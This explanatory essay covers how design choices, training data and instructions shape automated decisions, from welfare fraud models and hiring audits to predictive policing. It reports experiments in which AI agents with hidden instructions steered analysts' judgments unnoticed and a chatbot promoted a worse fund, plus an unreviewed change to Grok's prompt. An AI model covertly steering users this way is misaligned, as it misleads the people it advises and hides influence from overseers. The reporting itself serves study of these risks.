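In Amsterdam's pilot of a model for screening welfare applications, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same cases. The comparison with caseworkers is therefore more reliable for the earlier test than for the pilot.

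Nobody has established why the bias reversed. A threshold that was too low explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged those people. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrongful flags in each group. The labels may also have contributed, because a flag counted as wrong if investigators decided there was nothing to investigate, and the city admitted that this judgment was subjective. If investigators became more lenient towards one group, the model would appear more biased against that group even if the model had not changed.

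The model was already more likely to wrongly flag parents than people without children, and the corrective reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Five traits with two values each make 32 groups, which would average 50 pilot applications and only a few wrongful flags each.

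In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but did not correct. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. He has a point, because the audit compared the model with an ideal of equal treatment that the caseworkers had also failed to meet. That does not mean the city should have kept the model, which was no more accurate than the caseworkers and would have sent more people for investigation.

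Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports this, at least for tests on old data. The city discovered the new bias through its pilot, which subjected real applicants to it.

### Language models that rank CVs

Matched applicants work well for testing language models because an auditor can easily submit the same CV under thousands of names. Audits have produced conflicting results about which applicants the models favour.

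| Audit | What the models did | Who was favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Ranked CVs by their similarity to a job description | White over Black names, male over female names |
| An, Huang and colleagues (2025) | Scored CVs for entry-level jobs | Women overall, but Black men scored lower than white men |
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Decided whom to interview, with realistic details about the employer | Black over white candidates, women over men |

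*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, by Wilson and Caliskan, found that white names were favoured in 85% of comparisons and female names in 11%. These percentages count statistical tests in which a group came out ahead, so they don't measure how much an individual applicant would lose. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An and colleagues, estimated from about 361,000 CVs that the differences in scores would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

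The audits differ in ways that could each explain the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so a computer can compare it with other texts. The other researchers tested chatbots, which developers train further on how to respond, often to avoid discrimination. That training might overcorrect, though none of these audits can prove it.

An audit's result can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias when the prompt was bare and artificial. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite the instruction not to discriminate. An employer that writes its own prompt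 therefore cannot rely on an audit the vendor did with a different prompt. The study did not test the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

For an applicant, the direction of the bias matters more than its average across studies. If one employer's software favours men and another's favours women, an audit that pooled the two might find no bias, although both were unfair. Recruiters are unlikely to correct these biases, given how closely participants in the University of Washington experiment followed recommendations that favoured either group.

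### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

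The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require the audit to test whether the tool selects people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group, even though it ignored their qualifications.

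Auditors also have considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may even leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems they encountered. They work for a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but they also have experience using the existing ones.

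A larger gap is in which tools the law covers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these criteria. An employer can say, and may believe, that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that recruiters know how much weight they give it.

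Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 reports and 13 notices. Because employers can decide that the law does not apply to them, the researchers could not tell whether the others were breaking it or had no tool that it covered.

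In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the city's department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. The department acted mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

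The department accepted most of the recommendations and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, whose early priorities include automated decisions. This may change employers' behaviour, but the law still lets them classify their own tools.

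### What audits miss

An audit of a system's scores does not measure the decisions people make after seeing them. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests, not with judges' decisions, so the 45% false positive rate does not mean that judges jailed 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested. Human review could reduce the disparity in decisions, as it did in Allegheny County when hotline workers ignored some of their tool's high scores, or leave it unchanged, as in the hiring experiment. If an agency recorded both the recommendation and the final decision, an auditor could test each separately.

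Systems also change after an audit. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs in the 2017–18 version remained in 2020–21. Lighthouse Reports' published results therefore apply to the last version, not to the ones that selected people in earlier years. New York's yearly audits would miss a change made the month after an audit. Even an unchanged model can produce different results, as in Amsterdam, where the same model passed one test and failed the next because the applicants and circumstances were new.

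Auditors often depend on the system owner's honesty as well. Amsterdam could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation but acknowledged that the city could have made up the numbers, and the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. Deliberate interference would be even harder to find. If the director of the hypothetical benefits office kept a private list of exempt addresses, copies of Ana's claim would not reveal it unless one of them used an address on the list. Totals by gender or nationality would look normal. Inspecting the code could reveal the list, but only if the office handed over the code it actually ran.

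Many systems are never audited. For its Rotterdam investigation, Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, and Rotterdam disclosed the most, including its model and code. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its model for bias. The published record therefore over-represents organisations that agreed to be examined or could not prevent it. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have become the standard examples of biased welfare software partly because they gave investigators access to their files, while cities that refused every request have no published false positive rates.

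## How designers' choices change the decisions

An audit tests one finished system, but the system's developers could have built many others from the same data. They choose the label the system predicts, as when a health algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, and make many smaller choices that people outside the team seldom hear about. Researchers can measure how much these choices matter by keeping the data fixed and varying the design.

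### 61,440 versions of one model

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) examined different ways to design a model that predicts who has public health insurance, using American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. It considered nine design choices, each with two to five options, including whether the model could use race or sex, whether to group ages into bands, which of four common types of model to train, and where to set the threshold. Combining the options in every possible way gives 61,440 versions.

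The accuracy of these versions ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. For each racial group, the researchers calculated the share of insured people the model identified and the model's false positive rate. The fairness score is the largest gap between any two groups on either measure. It is 0 if both measures are the same for every group, and 1 if, for example, the model mislabels every uninsured person in one group and none in another. The fairness scores of the 61,440 versions ranged from 0 to 1.

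Accuracy and the size of the gap were only weakly related, so a developer could often have chosen a fairer version without losing accuracy. About 38% of the variation in fairness came from how the developer split the data into training and testing sets. Another 31% came from the combination of that split with the threshold, and 8% from the threshold alone. Leaving out race or sex, probably the choice the public would ask about first, explained less than 1% by itself.

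The extreme scores should be treated with some caution because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and an error rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%. This may also be why the split mattered so much, since it determines which members of small groups end up in the test data. The options also included practices that Simson and colleagues advise against, such as dropping small groups from the data, so the range of scores doesn't show how much results would vary among careful developers.

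The same model could also look fair or unfair depending on how someone tested it. Simson and colleagues evaluated every version in 28 ways, such as combining all minorities into one group or using only data from Los Angeles. For about 95% of the versions, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these tests. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the main test and 0, the fairest possible score, in another. They call choosing a test for its flattering result "fairness hacking". New York City's audit rules for hiring software make this possible.

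### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two equally accurate models can produce different decisions for many people. If the only possible decisions are yes and no, the models' decisions differ only when exactly one model is wrong, so the share of people affected can be as high as the sum of the two error rates. For two models that are each 90% accurate, that is up to 20% of people.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County to measure how much predictions depend on which of several similarly accurate models a developer picks. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of defendants. Across all the models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of defendants depended on the developer's choice.

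In the invented benefits office, suppose the developer trains one model that uses address changes and another that ignores them. Six claimants get these scores:

| Claimant | Committed fraud | Score with address changes | Score without address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 83 | 61 |
| Bram | Yes | 91 | 88 |
| Carla | No | 76 | 84 |
| Deniz | Yes | 78 | 72 |
| Emil | No | 40 | 45 |
| Fay | No | 22 | 30 |

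At a threshold of 80, the model with address changes flags Ana and Bram, while the model without them flags Bram and Carla. Each model catches Bram, misses Deniz and wrongly flags one honest person, so each is right about four of the six people. If the director keeps address changes and lowers the threshold to 75, the office flags Ana, Bram, Carla and Deniz. It then catches Deniz but wrongly flags both Ana and Carla, so it is still right about four of the six. All three arrangements have the same accuracy, but Ana avoids investigation only under the second and Carla only under the first.

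An office can use disagreement between models to decide which files to give a caseworker. When two equally accurate models disagree, each is right half the time, because otherwise one would be more accurate overall. By the break-even formula, a caseworker reviewing those files improves on either model if they override wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones. Most offices never learn which files the models disagree on, because they keep one model and discard the rest.

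### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Officials can also change a system's output without altering the model's estimate of risk. Since about 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software to help officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation. An officer enters facts such as the person's criminal record and family ties. The software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then makes a recommendation, which the officer can override.

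Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had altered the software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release, even for people it rated as low risk. The New York Civil Liberties Union later obtained records from ICE's New York office. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

The software change cannot explain the whole drop. The Trump administration had ordered immigration officers to detain more people, and many would have done so whatever the software recommended. But the change removed a reason to hesitate. In Kentucky, a recommendation of leniency had been enough to change bail decisions. After 2017, an ICE officer who wanted to release someone had to do so without such a recommendation.

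### England's exam formula

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers for a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For large classes, its formula did not use the predicted grades. It took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of the ranking.

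Suppose one pupil in 20 usually fails physics at a school, and this year's class of 20 has a similar academic record. The formula will fail whoever the teacher ranked last, even if the teacher expected that pupil to pass comfortably. At a school where nobody had failed recently, the same pupil might have passed.

The formula set 39.1% of A-level grades, which decide university places, below the teachers' predictions. Classes of five or fewer kept the predicted grades because they had too little data for the formula. Such classes are more common in private schools, so the exception favoured their pupils. The government abandoned the formula four days after publishing the results and let pupils keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

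Ofqual had a real problem because teachers' predictions were generous. After the reversal, about 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. But Ofqual could not calculate whether it was worse to inflate grades or to hold down an unusually good pupil at a school with poor results. Williamson's instruction had largely settled that question before Ofqual chose a formula.

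### Changed instructions to Grok

Developers can change a language model's output without retraining it by editing the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

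xAI said in a statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early on 14 May, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The company said the update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. xAI said the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

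xAI was explaining its own failures, and it did not name the employee behind the change in May. Its explanations are still useful evidence, because it had little reason to exaggerate how easily one edit could alter answers across a platform. Grok does not decide cases, but a benefits office that used a language model to assess claims would control it with the same kind of text.

### An agent with a secretly assigned preference

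Grok's answers were odd enough for users to notice, but a preference for one of two reasonable options is much harder to spot. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that AI agents write the code and run the numbers while experts make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

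Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour working with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the service or end it. The board wanted it to raise productivity by at least 3% to 4%. The analysts had to make four decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

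| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that did and did not enrol, or a direct comparison adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production |

Both options were defensible in every case, but the choice could determine the result. In a hypothetical example, the service would raise productivity by 5% on the 40% of farms that enrolled and by 1% on the rest. The estimated gain would meet the board's threshold if it covered only enrolled farms (5%), but not if it covered the full membership (2.6%).

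A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of the four decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

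Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

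The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial had only 50 recommendations to compare, against about 200 analytical decisions, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for those decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

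Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. A board that read only their explanations would have had little chance of discovering how much the agent contributed.

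Neither option was wrong, as with the equally qualified candidates in the hiring experiment, so accepting the agent's suggestion was not in itself automation bias. The trial also didn't compare the agent with an opinionated human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive. It does show that whoever writes an agent's instructions can influence an expert's conclusions without giving the expert false information.

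The trial had other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Almost a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to take sides, unlike an ordinary user's agent. Without those instructions, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so most analysts who use it would get the same case.

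Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the comparison:

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 6% | 55% |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

These percentages correspond to about three of 50 analyses and six of 11. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), says that the 11 chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, which makes this comparison weaker evidence than the randomised results. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the agent prevented many mistakes. The agent may therefore have made the analysts' work both more reliable and easier for the agent's owner to steer.

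An instruction does not always change an agent's analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) used data from a project in which many research teams had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The human researchers' results had varied with their own views on immigration. When the prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view, their average estimates barely changed. But *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents drew different conclusions from identical numbers when the description of the topic changed, and more often found an effect when the description fitted what the model had already rated as likely. The agents in these studies had no person to persuade, so the findings do not contradict Anthropic's result.

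### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a University of Bayreuth experiment in which online participants were asked to invest up to 100 units of virtual money in each of six periods and to choose between two funds. Both funds tracked the same index and differed only in their fees, so the choice had a right answer. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

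An investor who puts in 100 units each period keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 of them after fees with the 9% fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the 3% fund, before any change in the index. An investor who puts in 45 units keeps more with the 9% fund, 39.1 units compared with 37.8. The 3% fund is better above about 67 units, regardless of how the index moves. Participants fixed the amount before they saw the exact fees, so one fund was always the better choice for them.

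Some investors then chatted with an AI adviser based on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Others got advice from another participant, who would earn a £2.50 commission if they picked a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the shares were as follows:

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
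|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated sponsor | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the researchers asked the model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its advice could have prevented most mistakes. When it was instructed to promote the worse fund, its advice nearly doubled the number of mistakes.

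Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. This knowledge made no significant difference. But they did not know which fund would trigger the bonus, so the experiment does not rule out that a more specific warning would help.

Human advisers were less effective in both directions. They were amateurs, but professional financial advisers were also less effective in a smaller test, though by a narrower margin. A bank that wanted to sell a poor fund would also need to instruct a chatbot only once, but it would have to persuade each of its human advisers, and some might refuse.

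Based on the published fees and returns, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so accepting the advice could be a reasonable way to save effort. The researchers also tested the different kinds of advice at different times, so the comparison between chatbots and people is less reliable than the comparison between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one.

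The blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment with 233 people, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. AI advisers with a hidden aim shifted participants' preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

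### Whether written rules are easier to contest

Defenders of automation can accept that designers influence decisions, but reply that people do so under any arrangement and that a written rule leaves evidence. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that it is extremely hard to establish why a person made a decision, whereas an algorithm's designers have to specify its goal and inputs. With suitable legal requirements, outsiders can examine those choices and test what would happen under different ones.

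Ofqual published a long technical report on England's exam formula on the day of the results, and critics could quickly show how the formula treated small classes and good pupils at weak schools. If thousands of teachers had privately marked such pupils down, nobody could have identified the rule responsible and withdrawn it, as happened with the formula four days after the results. But pupils saw the details only after they had their grades, too late for some who had already lost a university place.

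The detention tool supports the argument only in part. The public learned about the change from journalists, not from ICE, so writing the rule into software did not make it visible. But the software kept rating people as low risk, which left a record that officers' private judgment would not have left. Lawyers used those ratings to show that the New York office had almost stopped releasing people whom ICE itself did not consider dangerous.

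xAI published Grok's prompts after the first failure, but this did not prevent the next. It traced the July posts to code that had changed the bot's instructions, a change that someone reading the published prompts might not have seen. Users noticed both problems because the answers were bizarre or offensive, but an instruction to be slightly kinder about one company's products could have gone unnoticed for months.

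In Anthropic's trial, anyone who had read the hidden instructions would have known which options the agent favoured. The analysts could not read them, and the analysts' own explanations were a poor substitute. Reading the instructions would not have revealed the agent's ordinary preferences, because it had no instruction to choose the same five options in 91% of runs. Those preferences came from training, and a user can discover them only by running the agent many times. This is possible with software, but a human adviser cannot start the same case afresh a hundred times.

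In the Bayreuth experiment, investors who knew about the bank's interest followed its chatbot anyway. Disclosure may therefore do more good if it reaches a regulator, who can read the chatbot's instructions and ban them, than if it reaches a customer in the middle of a conversation.

A log of changes at the benefits office would show when the director lowered the threshold from 80 to 75, and Carla's lawyer could ask why. But for Ana to learn that an equally accurate model would not have flagged her, the office would also have to keep the versions it rejected.

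## How training data carries human influence

Developers who make identical design choices will still build different models if their training data differs. People shape that data by making decisions that an organisation records and later uses as labels, by labelling examples specifically for training, and by adding material to change what a model learns.

### Amazon's past applicants

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants' CVs from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people who knew it. The software learned from CVs that the company had received over ten years. Most of them came from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the team had realised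 that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges.

A model can learn such a penalty even if its training data doesn't record gender. Suppose that managers hired 100 of 800 male applicants and 10 of 200 female applicants. Forty of the women mentioned a women's club or team on their CVs, and managers hired two of them. CVs with the word "women's" therefore succeeded 5% of the time, compared with about 11% for all other CVs. A model trained on these decisions will predict a lower chance of hiring for CVs that contain the word.

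If managers had hired men and women at the same rate, the model would have had no basis for penalising the word, however few women applied. But a tool that selects CVs resembling those of existing staff could penalise anything rare among them, even if past managers had been fair.

Amazon's recruiting tool is weak evidence of how much bias an otherwise accurate system would inherit. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that the tool returned results almost at random, which would have been reason enough to abandon it.

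### Two districts and one patrol

Police records have a further problem, because a model trained on them can determine where the next records come from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 offences in the north and 10 in the south. Every day, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded offences. The patrol records one offence a day wherever it goes, and nobody records any others. The patrol therefore goes north every day, and the north's total keeps rising while the south's stays at 10.

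| | Recorded in the north | Recorded in the south | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| After 1,000 days | 1,011 | 10 | 99% |

Every new record here comes from the north, so 1,000 days of data contain nothing new about the south. More data usually brings an estimate closer to the truth because chance errors cancel out, but here the software would keep sending the patrol north even if crime in the south doubled. Its predictions would also look accurate, because the patrol finds an offence every day in the place the software chose.

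Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this feedback loop in an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime predictions to police. The algorithm borrows its formula from earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The predicted crime rate λ in an area is a background rate μ plus a contribution from each earlier recorded offence, where tᵢ is the time of that offence. The parameter θ sets the size of each contribution, and ω sets how quickly it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a common objection to the comparison with earthquakes, that police patrols, unlike seismographs, are not everywhere.

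Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

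The feedback simulation assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the algorithm's data. The algorithm then estimated with increasing confidence that most crime was in the areas it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what a feedback loop would do but doesn't establish that Oakland had one.

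Critics replied that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that the study used drug crime because the survey provided a measure of it independent of the police. She adds that the feedback loop would arise even if the survey estimates were wrong, because the algorithm can make representative records unrepresentative.

### Why the gap persists and how to correct it

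A less extreme rule would send patrols to each district in proportion to its records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this rule does not solve the problem. If crime is equal and police record only what patrols find, the north's share of the records settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the districts start with 11 and 10 records, that share will usually settle between 30% and 75%. A longer history reduces the randomness but preserves the original imbalance. If past patrols left 600 records in the north and 300 in the south, the north's share will stay close to two thirds.

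A small real difference in crime between districts leads to a much larger difference in patrols. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second district. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would split about 48 to 52. Residents can report crimes where no officer is present, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

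Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the records that patrols generate. The chance of discarding a record equals the share of patrols that its district receives. Suppose that 90% of patrols go north and that half of all patrols find an offence in either district:

| Over 1,000 days | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Offences found | 450 | 50 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
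| Records added to the data | 45 | 45 |

The data now show equal crime. In simulations based on two areas of Oakland, the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol to one of them, while the corrected model came close to the right share of 57%. But the correction needs some patrols in both districts. If the rule always sent the patrol north, the correction would discard every new record from the north and have none from the south. The invented benefits office would likewise have to investigate some low-scoring claims to correct its data.

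The proof also assumes that the rates at which patrols find crime and residents report it match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail without this assumption. If officers overlook offences in one district that they would record in the other, reweighting the records cannot recover the missing offences.

### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

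The best evidence against the charge of bias comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps showing 20 small areas to patrol in their spare time on duty. Either an algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the areas, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when an analyst did. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

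The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that PredPol's founders ran the Los Angeles study, and that Lum and Isaac had used none of the company's actual predictions. The trial's design also limits what it can show about feedback. It compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, and it alternated between the two day by day in the same divisions, so it could not detect gradual change in the records.

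The Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any feedback loop would therefore lead police to places where residents are asking for help. They are less optimistic about models trained on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. But victims report crime more often in some places than in others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate.

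Semsar and colleagues ran 300-day simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot maps, an older method that directs patrols to places with many recorded crimes. The maps produced feedback loops too. PredPol's algorithm had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight scenarios and was usually the fairest by race. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every scenario, so its advantage might not last beyond the simulated period.

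The direction of the bias depended on the records. The algorithm focused increasingly on Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but on white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used data on all crimes. A feedback loop strengthens whatever imbalance the records contain, so the resulting bias may differ from what critics expect.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed real PredPol predictions and found that they were more common in poorer areas and in areas with more Black and Latino residents. The reporters could not establish whether officers had followed the predictions. Without that information, nobody can tell how much the software influenced the data it later received.

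### People who label data for training

Developers also pay people to label examples, and often save time by having an AI system suggest each label for a person to check. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this arrangement, the 2,784-person experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers asked online workers in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

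Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

That change can matter when the labels train another model. Suppose that an AI suggests 10,000 labels, of which 1,000 are wrong:

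| | Without extra work | With extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 60% | 50% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 6% | 4% |
| AI errors left in the data | 400 | 500 |
| New errors by reviewers | 540 | 360 |
| Total errors | 940 | 860 |

The extra work reduces the total number of errors but leaves more of the AI's own mistakes in the data. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2010 which found that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's suggestions than when they label from scratch. Training averages out random errors more easily than systematic ones, so the data with fewer errors might produce a worse model. Beck and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

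Participants corrected 82% of figures with a typing error, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor a run of three wrong suggestions at the start made much difference.

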